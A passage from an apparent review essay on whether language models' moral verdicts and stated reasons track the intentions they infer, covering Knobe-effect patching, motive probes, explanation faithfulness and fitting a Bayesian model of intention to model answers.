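With the best choice of layer, the difference fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral 7B and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B. The procedure doesn't change the model's weights, so it needs no further training.

Raimondi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a specific set of middle-to-late layers encodes the bias. They also found that the fine-tuned models' activations for good and bad side effects differed most in those layers. But the replacement experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The residual stream at a given layer contains the results of all the layers before it, so replacing it there in effect joins the lower layers of the pretrained model to the upper layers of the fine-tuned one. The result shows that those upper layers cannot produce the effect from the pretrained model's activations,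 but it doesn't show which of the earlier layers matter.

Replacing the activations near the end of the network would remove the effect almost automatically, because the pretrained model would have done nearly all the computation. Raimondi and colleagues also found a low difference with earlier replacements, such as at layer 11 in Llama, layer 15 in Mistral and layer 19 in Gemma, and these results are more informative.

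A difference of zero could also mean that the patched model had stopped responding to the story, since a model that gave every scenario a 5 would show no Knobe effect. Raimondi and colleagues therefore tested the patched models on four standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Their average scores were only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points below those of the fine-tuned models. But Mistral's score fell by 9.8 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, all three patched models scored closer to the pretrained version than to the fine-tuned one. The replacement seems to have undone much of the fine-tuning, not just the part that produced the Knobe effect.

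None of the benchmarks tests whether the patched model can still recognise an intention. A better check would use stories in which the agent wants the harm, needs it as a means or causes it by accident. If the model still rated these cases differently but no longer showed the Knobe effect, the replacement would have removed a specific bias. If it rated them all the same, the replacement would have removed its ability to judge intentions at all.

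### What indifference reveals

The Knobe effect may not be a bias. Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, argue that observers learn more about someone's state of mind from behaviour that breaks a norm than from behaviour that follows one.

Suppose that half of all chairmen care about the environment. Those who don't care will start any profitable programme. Those who care will always start one that helps the environment, but will start one that harms it only 20% of the time. The probability that a chairman doesn't care is then still 50% after he starts a helpful programme, but rises to 83% after he starts a harmful one. An observer who reasons this way uses the badness of the outcome to interpret the choice, without first deciding how much blame the chairman deserves.

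This cannot be the whole explanation, because Knobe's chairman says in both versions that he does not care. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review, adds that people expect others to prevent bad events and promote good ones. Someone who says he does not care about a harm therefore seems to welcome it, while someone who says the same about a benefit does not. When researchers made the harmful chairman less welcoming of the harm and the helpful one more welcoming of the benefit, people judged the two side effects equally intentional.

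These replies preserve the Bayesian order, in which the observer learns about the agent's attitude from what the agent says and does. But welcoming a harm is different from intending it. A chairman delighted by the pollution would have started the programme even if it caused no pollution, so under the removal test the pollution is still a side effect.

Another reply is that "intentionally" does not mean "intended". Bratman held that a pilot can kill children intentionally without intending their deaths, and the chairman's story may be similar. According to the same review, people rarely called the side effect intentional when they could choose other descriptions. Instead, they said that the chairman brought it about knowingly, equally often in the harmful and helpful versions. Levine and colleagues noted that the effect is also much weaker when the question is about the agent's intention.

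Almeida and colleagues and Raimondi and colleagues both asked language models whether the agent acted intentionally, without offering "knowingly" as an option. Their results may therefore be weak evidence of how models answer the OffTheRails question of whether the agent intended the outcome. A model might give Bill a high rating because it treats knowledge of a near-certain death as a form of intention, as English courts can. But that alone wouldn't produce a Knobe effect, because an agent who knew that a gadget would help babies should then get an equally high rating. Researchers could give models the same scenarios and ask separately about "intended", "intentionally" and "knowingly". If ratings of harmful and helpful side effects differed only for "intentionally", the Knobe effect would be a poor reason to distrust models' ratings of what an agent intended.

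### Suffering as evidence of intent

The theory of dyadic morality makes the influence of bad outcomes part of moral judgment itself. According to this theory, which the psychologist Kurt Gray and others developed, people understand every wrong as an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. When they see suffering with no obvious cause, they look for someone to blame, and may settle on the government or God. Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, states the inference from suffering to intention as:

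P(A | S, H) ∝ P(S | A, H) × P(A)

Here A is how intentional the agent seems, S is the suffering and H is the extent to which the act caused the harm. The formula is a version of Bayes' rule, like the one in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, but it uses the outcome as evidence instead of the agent's choice. Varshney cites the Knobe effect as evidence for this kind of inference but does not defend the theory against its rivals.

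Harm is good evidence of intent when the observer doesn't know what the agent expected. If people who want to hurt someone succeed 90% of the time, and people who mean no harm cause it 10% of the time, seeing the harm multiplies the odds of bad intent by nine. But in the chairman's story, the programme will harm the environment whatever he wants. The harm is equally likely whether or not he intends it, so by this formula it isn't evidence of his intention. Varshney's account yields the Knobe effect only with a separate assumption that bad outcomes raise the inferred intention.

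The formula has the same difficulty with the switch and loop cases, because the man on the side track dies in both. The theory better fits another OffTheRails finding, that participants gave lower intention ratings when the harm was inevitable. According to Varshney, people check whether the harm would have happened without the agent's intention and, if so, treat it as a tragedy.

### Motives in models from 2026

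Recent studies suggest that language models attribute less malice than people do, even when their verdicts are similar. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026), five models judged a physician who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. The physician either stays silent or reports the fraud to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. The models were GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 8B.

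The models broadly matched people's ranking of the physician's moral character but attributed different motives to him. On a six-point scale, they on average rated his desire to help others 1.13 points higher than people did, and his desire to harm or humiliate others 1.07 points lower. In four of the five models, the rating for hostile motives was also less closely related to the judgment of character. This resembles the weak link between intention and permissibility in OffTheRails, and may likewise be due to the models' ratings being bunched near the ends of the scale.

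Wu and Shi found a similar pattern in Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. All four models rated a physician who reported the fraud as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. The gap in hostility ranged from 0.08 to 1.71 points.

A low rating could mean that a model doesn't detect hostility, or that it detects it but doesn't report it. To find out which, Wu and Shi examined the activations of Gemma 4 12B just before it gave each rating. They trained a linear probe for each motive on short texts that stated the motive outright. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates a property from a model's activations. They put the probe's estimate and the model's rating on a common scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite. The table shows the results for a physician who reports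 the fraud within the clinic.

| Motive | Estimate from activations | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Helping others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | -0.11 | -0.15 |
| Harming others | 0.10 | -0.02 |

The model's ratings of self-interest and hostility did not reliably differ from the probes' estimates, so it does not seem to represent more of either than it reports. Its ratings of duty and helpfulness were much higher than the probes' estimates. Instructing the model to be franker might therefore lower its ratings of duty and helpfulness, but would probably not raise its ratings of self-interest and hostility.

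The model did attribute hostility when the story gave a reason for it. Adding a sentence about a grudge raised the hostility estimate by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. In a similar story about an insurance employee, people who explained the employee's behaviour in their own words mentioned a hostile motive in 8.5% to 16.3% of answers, depending on the version. Gemma mentioned a hostile motive in at most 1% of answers, but in 55% to 93% when the story included a grudge.

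These attributions respond to evidence, but they start out more charitable than people's. The probe's estimates did not always match the ratings. A sentence about professional rivalry raised Gemma's self-interest rating by 0.50 but hardly changed the probe's estimate. A probe measures only one direction in the activations, so it can miss information stored in another form. Wu and Shi could not examine the activations of the Claude models, whose low hostility ratings may have a different cause.

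None of these whistleblowing stories varies whether the harm is a means or a side effect. They test whether a language model infers that the agent wanted to hurt someone, which is closer to the malice in the Bayesian model's prior than to the intended hit in the loop case. A language model could rarely infer malice and still infer that the bystander in the loop case needs the trolley to hit the man.

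Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about the order of inference in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They trained probes on the activations of five open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to detect whether an agent had acted deliberately. The probes were nearly 90% accurate in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and both Qwen models, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then shifted the activations along the direction that the probe had found. Shifting them toward "deliberate" tended to increase the blame the model assigned, and shifting them the other way tended to reduce it. This held in all five models for shifts made 60% or 80% of the way through the network, and random shifts of the same size did not have the same effect.

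In these models, a representation of intention can influence a moral judgment, as the Bayesian order requires. Moral judgments could also influence how the models represent intention. To test that, researchers would have to vary how bad the outcome appears to the model and see whether its intention rating changes.

However, Yu and colleagues define intention as performing the action deliberately, whether or not the agent intended the result. Ned and Oscar both throw the switch deliberately, so a probe for deliberate action should classify both the same way. A probe for double effect would need training on pairs of cases like these, in which the deliberate act and the death are the same but only one agent needs the trolley to hit the man.

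## Whether the reasons language models give follow the intention they infer

A language model can infer that an agent intended a harm, condemn the act and cite the doctrine of double effect without any one of these causing another. The reason it states may therefore have little to do with its verdict, but researchers can check whether that reason varies with the inferred intention, as it should if the intention mattered.

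### Three requirements

Suppose a model judges the loop case, where only the man's body can stop the trolley, and the version with a boulder behind him that would stop it anyway. A reason that tracks intention should meet three requirements:

1. It mentions the role of the harm when that role differs. If the model rejects the loop and permits the boulder version, its reason should include the fact that only the loop rescue depends on hitting the man. "Killing is wrong" would not explain the difference, because the man dies in both.
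2. It changes when the role changes. If the model objects that the agent uses the man in the loop case, that objection should disappear once the boulder is there.
3. It predicts the verdict on a new case. A model that rejects the loop because it is wrong to use someone's body to save others should also object to stopping the warehouse forklift with a worker's body, but should raise no such objection if a pillar would stop it anyway.

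A model that permits both trolley acts because five lives outweigh one doesn't need to mention the man's role. Its reason may accurately explain its judgments even though it doesn't depend on the intention the model infers.

A model that met all three requirements might still reach its verdicts in some other way and then generate reasons to fit them. Failure to meet a requirement is easier to interpret, because it shows that the stated reason is at best incomplete.

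### What five models wrote about the trolley cases

Madur's study of five models provides some evidence on this question, although its stories differ in more than whether the harm is a means or a side effect. Madur asked each model for a verdict, two or three sentences of reasoning, a one-sentence principle and a label for its ethical framework, chosen from utilitarian, deontological, virtue ethics, care ethics, contractualist and other.

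All five models said it was permissible to pull the switch and labelled their answers utilitarian. GPT-5.5 also said that the one worker was not being used as a means as directly as in some other trolley problems. Someone who only counted lives would have no reason to add this. Claude seems to have drawn a similar contrast, though Madur printed only part of its reply.

GPT-5.5 gave its principle as minimising the overall loss of life, but that principle would also permit pushing the stranger off the footbridge, which GPT-5.5 rejected. Its remark about means fits the two verdicts better than its principle or its label. A researcher who recorded only the label would have wrongly concluded that how the death came about made no difference to GPT-5.5's verdicts.

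The table compares the principles that the models gave for the footbridge with their verdicts on the loop.

| Model | Principle given for the footbridge | Permitted the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Do not deliberately kill an innocent person as a means to save others | No |
| GPT-5.5 | Do not intentionally kill an innocent person as a means to a good outcome | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Do not use an individual merely as a means | Yes |
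| Qwen3.5-397B | Do not use people merely as means to a greater good | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Choose the greatest net benefit | Yes |

The reasons DeepSeek and Qwen gave do not meet the requirement that a reason predict the verdict on a new case. In the loop case, the agent uses the man to stop the trolley, so their principle forbids throwing the switch, yet both models permitted it. Both had also objected that pushing the stranger would be "directly causing" the harm. That objection may be closer to what determined their verdicts, since it could distinguish pushing someone from throwing a switch.

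Claude and GPT-5.5 gave principles that fit their verdicts on the loop case only if hitting the man counts as intentionally killing him, which raises the problem of closeness again. The wording of DeepSeek's and Qwen's principles avoids this problem, as Quinn's does.

DeepSeek's and Qwen's answers would be partly defensible if their replies to the loop case denied that the agent was using the man. The error would then be in misreading the layout of the tracks rather than in failing to apply their own principle. Madur released all the replies, so other researchers could check this.

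DeepSeek also used the language of means when judging a story about theft. It condemned a middle-class professional for taking food from a supermarket without paying, saying that this treated the supermarket and its staff "merely as a means to an end". But it permitted the same theft by an unemployed parent with hungry children and by a working-class parent whose pay was late. Need is a good reason to judge the parents differently, but they use the supermarket in the same way as the professional does. DeepSeek seems to have added the phrase to support a condemnation it would have reached anyway because of the professional's circumstances.

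These are single replies that Madur chose as illustrations, so they show that such mismatches occur but not how often.

### Ethical labels and reasoning traces

Turning on reasoning mode changed the models' ethical labels more often than their verdicts. Madur also compared each label with as much of the model's reasoning trace (the text it produced before answering) as the provider showed.

| Model | Verdict changed | Label changed | Traces containing a listed word | Label matched the trace |
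|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 25 of 286 | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 264 of 265 | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 91 of 200 | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 296 of 296 | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 298 of 298 | 92% |

The first two columns of figures suggest that labels are only loosely related to verdicts, since a model can keep its verdict but describe it as following a different theory. Some of these label changes are noise, because even with the reasoning setting unchanged, a model's three answers to the same story had different labels in 4 to 22 of the 100 stories. Labels also have more ways to change, since there are six possible labels and only two verdicts.

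Madur compared labels with traces by counting words. Each theory except "other" had a list of typical words and phrases, such as "outcome", "maximize" and "greatest good" for utilitarianism and "duty", "dignity" and "mere means" for deontology. Madur dropped traces without any matches, labeled each remaining trace with the theory that had the most, and calculated how often this label agreed with the one the model had chosen.

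The 24% for Claude is weak evidence that its label misdescribes its reasoning. It comes from 25 traces and has a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 40%. Most of Claude's traces were short and expressed moral ideas in ordinary language that the lists didn't cover. OpenAI provided only summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning, and fewer than half of them contained a listed word. The method can easily miss a reason because it counts only exact matches. For example, DeepSeek's footbridge principle forbids using an individual "merely as a means to an end, regardless of the consequences", which matches none of the listed phrases, although the deontological list includes "mere means" and "regardless of consequences".

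The figures of 90% and above may be inflated because the prompt asked the model to choose a label. A trace might only discuss whether to answer "utilitarian" or "deontological", and both words are on the lists. Madur did not check the method against traces that a person had classified.

Better labels would still be too coarse for studying double effect, because a model could apply the label "deontological" to an objection to using people, to pushing them or to any killing.

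### High-minded reasons as a default

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, tested whether models' moral explanations vary with the problem. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a story about stolen food. They posed each dilemma in three ways: directly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. They collected three replies to each version, more than 600 in total.

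Other language models then sorted the replies into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The lowest stages concern punishment and self-interest, the middle ones social expectations and rules, and the highest ones abstract principles. The models placed 86% of the replies in the two highest stages, compared with about 20% of people's answers in typical studies. They placed only 10% in stage 4, the most common stage in people at about 50%. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, and the three kinds of prompt did not differ significantly.

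Kasat and colleagues propose that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, which they call moral ventriloquism. They also compared each justification with the action the model chose and found a fairly strong relationship overall, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models regularly gave stage 5 or 6 justifications for actions that better fitted stage 3 or 4. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B.

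The gap between justification and action is hard to interpret, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons rather than acts. People can use reasons from any stage to defend stealing food or refusing to steal it. The models that did the scoring had probably also learned to favour high-minded language, and Kasat and colleagues didn't compare the models' scores with human ones. The researchers acknowledge a possible circularity, since developers train models to give the kind of answer that Kohlberg's scale ranks highest.

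The stages also don't identify which principle a model used. "Save the most lives" and "never use a person merely as a means" are both abstract principles, so a model could switch between them appropriately while staying at the same stage. The study therefore doesn't show that models ignore the role of the harm. Because it shows that models normally give a principled-sounding reason for almost any dilemma, a listener can infer little from such a reason about how the model reached its verdict.

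### Comparing explanations with what changes the answer

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) offers a more exact way to test explanations. It treats a model's explanations as faithful if they often cite the concepts that strongly affect its answers and rarely cite those that have little effect. A researcher changes one concept in a question at a time and measures two things: how much the answers change, and how often the explanations for both the original and the changed questions imply that the concept mattered. Faithfulness is how closely the two sets of measurements agree.

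Suppose adding the boulder raises a model's approval from 50% to 70%, while changing the colour of the trolley makes no difference. Faithful explanations would mention what stops the trolley much more often than its colour. If approval stayed at 60% with or without the boulder, but the explanations still gave the use of the man as the deciding reason, they would be unfaithful, even if each one stated the doctrine of double effect correctly.

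This method needs no access to the model's internals, so it would work on closed models such as Claude and GPT-5.5. Statistical mediation analysis could also estimate how much of the boulder's effect passes through the model's intention ratings. Yu and colleagues shifted a model's activations directly, an approach that doesn't rely on the model's explanations.

Studies of moral explanations have mostly used weaker tests. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* compared the reasons models gave before deciding with those they gave afterwards. In its 640 stories, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model chooses which person or group to save. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types, half consequentialist (concerned with results) and half deontological. About 53% of the reasons were consequentialist when the models reasoned first, and about 62% when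 they decided first.

Whether models reasoned before or after deciding also changed their choices. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. When they reasoned first, they saved more people but gave fewer reasons about results. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the study classed the equal value of every life as a deontological reason, and models that cited it more often also tended to save the larger group.

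Reasons given before a decision correlated more closely with the choices than reasons given afterwards. The study takes this as a sign that the earlier reasons are more faithful, but notes that it cannot establish causation. The correlations also compare whole models, so they show that models that often mention the number of lives tend to save more people, but not that mentioning it led a model to a particular choice. Kasat and colleagues review research on other kinds of question, in which even the traces of reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 often failed to reflect what drove the answer.

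The study also can't show whether models treat harm used as a means differently from harm caused as a side effect. None of its 16 types of reason concerns using a person, and none of its stories has one person's death as the means of saving another.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reasons with people's. Three people judged each of 500 short items selected from ETHICS, a set of moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of the items. For 100 everyday cases, people and models also explained a verdict of "morally wrong" by choosing one or more of ten principles, such as harm, justice, honesty and respect.

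Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of chosen principles by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. If one judge picks harm and justice and another picks harm and respect, the overlap is one third. The average overlap was 0.35 between people and models, 0.42 between two people and 0.69 between two of the three leading models.

People and models can therefore agree on a verdict while giving different reasons, but so can two people. The 0.35 figure is only slightly below the human one, and it covers four smaller open models as well as the three leading ones. A larger difference is that the leading models' reasons resemble each other much more than people's do, possibly because the models were trained similarly. The study treats these reasons as statements, not as causes of the verdicts. Its ten principles don't distinguish harm as a means from harm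 as a side effect.

### Why correct verdicts are not enough

Several philosophers argue that verdicts alone cannot show whether a model is morally competent. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers and Manzini distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, but it is competent only if it bases them on morally relevant considerations. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the "facsimile problem".

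The distinction matters most for predicting what a model will do next. A model that rejects pushing the stranger because it has memorised the footbridge case will be no help with a new case. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compare this with mathematics in *Discerning What Matters*. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. A model that perfectly predicted people's trolley verdicts would likewise copy any mistakes in them.

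In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found that 68 of the 69 papers they reviewed evaluated models' verdicts, and that 33 also asked for justifications. Although 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, none investigated whether the justifications were the real basis of the verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues argue that a justification has value only if the model would treat the consideration it expresses as equally binding in similar cases, because otherwise it doesn't help anyone predict or trust the model. DeepSeek's principle for the footbridge case fails this standard because the model did not follow it in the loop case.

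Joshua May, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, told UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, about the kind of test he and his colleagues propose. Researchers would write scenarios that models have not seen, then vary details that matter morally and details that don't. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, whereas it makes no difference whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday. To test double effect, researchers could vary the day of the week and whether the boulder is present, and a competent judge who accepts the doctrine should respond only to the boulder.

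One could reply that most people cannot justify their own verdicts on means and side effects, so they too would fail if competence required explaining them. It would be unfair to demand more of a language model.

This reply works against anyone who requires a correct explanation, but Haas and colleagues require only that relevant considerations produce the output. The evidence that people meet this condition is that their verdicts on matched pairs change with the role of the harm, and researchers can test models the same way. A bad explanation may also be harder to recognise when it comes from a model. People who could not explain their verdicts often admitted that they were unsure, whereas language models produce a polished principle for almost any dilemma.

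### Knowing the reasons and using them

Others think the sceptics underestimate what models know. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined a benchmark that scores models' answers against lists of considerations written by philosophers, and asked models to write such lists themselves. On 100 dilemmas, lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included. The same models' ordinary answers scored 68% to 72%.

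An answer that doesn't mention a consideration is poor evidence that the model is unaware of it. A model might know about double effect and leave it out because nobody asked for a complete list. But much smaller models did almost as well at listing considerations when asked. Llama 3.1 8B captured 86% of the philosophers' points, although its ordinary answers scored only 54%. If a small model can list most of the relevant considerations, listing double effect is not a sign of unusual competence. Zhu and Lazar distinguish knowing the considerations from organising them into a sound argument, and they think models need better training to close the gap.

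A model also has to identify the facts a principle applies to. Kilov and colleagues asked members of the public to compare moral analyses by six models with analyses by non-philosophers. On 12 published stories, three of them from the *Off The Rails* project, raters judged every model at least as good as the non-philosophers on every measure. The researchers then wrote 12 new stories that mixed morally relevant facts with irrelevant ones. On these, raters judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 worse than the non-philosophers at identifying the relevant facts, but judged no model worse at giving reasons for the facts it had identified.

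The human standard was fairly high because it included only the best of several human answers to each story. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result suggests that a model could fail on a matched pair by overlooking a boulder mentioned halfway through a long story and then arguing persuasively that the agent was using the man.

### What citing double effect proves

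A model that cites double effect fluently has learned the doctrine and can use its language in a suitable story. If the model also explains correctly that the rescue depends on hitting the man, it may have worked out the causal structure, or may only have remembered it if the case is famous. The citation doesn't prove that an inferred intention affected the verdict, or that the model will apply the doctrine next time.

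If models often cite double effect whatever their verdicts depend on, the citation is weak evidence that a verdict depends on whether the harm is a means or a side effect. Suppose 90% of models whose verdicts depend on this distinction would cite double effect when rejecting the loop case, but 75% of other models would too, because so many texts about trolleys mention it. The citation would then multiply the odds that a model's verdict depends on the distinction by only 1.2.

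A change between matched stories would be much stronger evidence. Suppose the model drops its objection and permits the act when the researcher adds the boulder. If 80% of the models that respond to the role would do this, but only 10% of the others would, the odds that this model responds to the role increase eightfold.

However, the boulder changes the tracks as well as the agent's likely intention. Thomson's two doctors would better test whether a model's reasons follow the intention itself, because their cases differ only in what each doctor intends. If the model condemns only the injection meant to kill, its reason should refer to that doctor's intention.

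## Fitting the Bayesian model to a language model's answers

Two matched stories can show that a language model's verdict changes, but not how much of the change comes from the intention it infers. A researcher could estimate this with the 2015 formula because it weighs harmful intent and the number of lives separately. They would collect the model's answers to many stories and find the weight on intention that best reproduces them. The weight ranges from 0, where only lives matter, to 1, where only intention matters.

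A literature search found no study that fits this formula, or a similar one, to a language model's moral judgments. Fränken and colleagues came closest. They collected both permissibility and intention ratings but did not fit a model of how one produces the other. Other researchers have built most of the parts needed for such a fit.

### Cognitive models fitted to language models

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fits a model of polite speech to language models' answers. In one of its stories, someone has baked a cake that the speaker would give one star out of five, and the language model picks what the speaker would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing". The cognitive model assumes speakers weigh three goals: giving information, being kind, and seeming to have a certain balance of the two. Each set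 of weights predicts how often the speaker will choose each phrase, so the observed counts show which weights are probable.

Two features of the study would carry over to moral judgment. Murthy and colleagues asked in separate prompts whether each phrase was true of the cake, and used the answers in fitting the Bayesian model. A moral study could use answers about intention in the same way. The researchers also told the language models to be informative rather than kind, and the estimated weight on being informative rose. Similarly, the weight on intention should fall if a language model is told to judge acts by their results alone. On held-out data, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random. Random weights are a weak baseline, so comparing the fit with a rival theory would be a harder test.

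Inverse planning, the other half of the 2015 model, has had a more direct test. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, described 47 choices between groups of sweets and asked which choices were better evidence that the person liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing it over two alternatives is slightly better evidence than choosing it over one. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated at 0.95 with that of a Bayesian model and at 0.97 with people's. Without the reasoning, the correlation with the Bayesian model was about 0.6. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, that correlation was 0.74 with reasoning. GPT-4o could therefore infer what someone wants from the options they reject, but less reliably when every option was unpleasant, as in most trolley stories.

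*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that others have estimated quantities such as attitudes to risk from language models' own choices. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) applies a test similar to the removal test to models' own conduct. For example, a user reports a heart attack and GPT-4 tells them to call an ambulance. If its advice changes when the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 intended the call, according to the test. Neither approach measures how a model judges someone else's intentions.

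### Language models that supply the facts

A language model can also extract the relevant facts from a story and pass them to a separate formula. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines language models with Bayesian inverse planning in this way to infer what people believe and want. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) did something similar for permissibility in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*.

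Kwon and colleagues took their main data from *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022), which collected 148 stories about breaking a rule. In some, a stranger offers a man named Hank between $100 and $1 million to damage his neighbour's property. Kwon and colleagues had an early version of GPT-4 estimate features such as the cost of repairing the damage, then predicted people's verdicts from those estimates in three ways. The last column of the table gives the average error in predicting the share of people who approved.

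| Source of the features | Source of their values | How they become a verdict | Correct verdicts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | GPT-4 answers directly | 84% | 29 points |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Regression | 83% | 10 points |
| Psychologists | GPT-4 | Regression | 84% | 10 points |
| Psychologists | GPT-4 | Psychologists' formulas where available | 84% | 11 points |
| Psychologists | People | Psychologists' formulas where available | 88% | 8 points |

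The combined systems were no better than GPT-4 alone at predicting the majority verdict, but much better at predicting how divided people were. Part of that advantage comes from training the regressions on people's judgments, since GPT-4 alone was given no such training. Jin and colleagues had instead put the psychological theory into the prompt, as a series of questions to answer before the verdict. This raised the older InstructGPT's accuracy from 64% to 66%, but when Kwon and colleagues tried it on GPT-4, accuracy fell from 84% to 72%.

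In a second experiment, about whether villagers may use a powerful new fishing hook, GPT-4's estimates of the consequences matched the true values almost exactly. People's estimates began to fall too early, before there were enough users for the fish to run out. The formula had been built around human estimates, so GPT-4's more accurate ones made it worse at predicting people's verdicts.

When fitting the Bayesian model to a language model's own verdicts, the researcher should use the language model's reading of each case, including its errors. In the loop case, for example, a language model that overlooks the boulder behind the man will treat both versions as rescues that depend on hitting him. If the researcher put the correct facts into the formula, that mistake would look like indifference to intention.

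*Morality is Contextual* (2025) also uses language models to extract features for a structured moral model. When language models judged the acts directly, choosing among three answers, they generally matched people's judgments only 44% to 46% of the time.

### Collecting the answers

The first step is to write new cover stories that can each be adapted to every track layout. The runaway forklift could be one. In another, floodwater could be heading for five campers while a gatekeeper decides whether to divert it into another channel. With about 20 such stories, a single odd phrase would be unlikely to produce the result.

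The stories can differ in irrelevant details. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 1,000 short cases with added distracting details, emotional anecdotes or unrelated chat histories. These additions changed how many morally relevant features the models listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. Even so, each story should come with a factual question, such as whether the five would survive if the man were not there.

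The permissibility and intention questions should be asked in separate conversations. Otherwise, a model that has just answered that an act is wrong might, for consistency, answer that the harm was intended. The two answers would then agree for a reason unrelated to double effect.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) provides a protocol for turning answers into probabilities. Each of 22 models answered every dilemma in three question forms and two answer orders, with ten repeats of each combination, giving 60 answers per dilemma. Each answer was sampled at temperature 1 in a fresh session. When half of 60 answers are yes, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points. Averaging over 20 cover stories reduces this margin, but the stories will also differ from one another, so the researcher should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole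 stories rather than single answers.

These probabilities depend on the sampling temperature, so they are not quite like the share of people who say yes. If a model gives the same answer all 60 times, as some do, a rating scale may be more informative.

Refusals can distort the estimates badly. In Himmelreich's data on the switch case, GPT-4o's approval rate is 30% if every response except a clear yes counts as a no, but 59% if only clear answers count. It is also hard to decide what counts as a refusal. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, a strict classifier labeled 436 of the 1,000 responses as refusals, but a looser one reclassified 299 of those because they went on to discuss the dilemma.

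Unequal refusal rates could produce an apparent means effect even when a model's clear answers show none. Suppose a model says yes in 80% of its clear answers to both the loop case and the boulder version, but refuses 30% of the time on the first and 10% on the second. If refusals count as no, approval is 56% for the loop case and 72% for the boulder version, the same as people's approval rates for Ned and Oscar. Researchers should report refusals for each version separately and fit the formula with and without them.

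### Estimating the weight

The researcher can now put the measured probability of harmful intent and the number of lives into the formula. For any weight w, it gives a predicted approval P for each story. The best weight makes the observed answers most probable:

L(w) = Π P^yes × (1 - P)^no

Here "yes" and "no" are the numbers of each answer to a story, and Π means multiplying across all the stories. The slopes of the two scores also need refitting, since Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues chose their slopes to match people, and so does the value of a brother. In a small survey by Sauter and Schirmer, people's answers shifted most when family or friends replaced strangers, whereas most models' answers shifted most when the story spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule.

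Before trusting the result, the researcher should test the procedure on simulated judges whose weights are known. If a simulated judge has a weight of 0.8 and the procedure returns 0.5, the procedure is faulty. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*. They asked ten frontier models which of two people was morally better, first with one act described for each person and then with two. A simulated judge that added up the acts should have produced a slope of 1, and their procedure recovered 0.97.

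The study's main result is that a rule can fit well and still be wrong. Adding the separate ratings of two acts explained 73% of the variation in how the models rated people. But all ten models ranked people with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong above people with two minor virtues, although the totals were nearly equal. Only this matched comparison showed that addition was the wrong rule.

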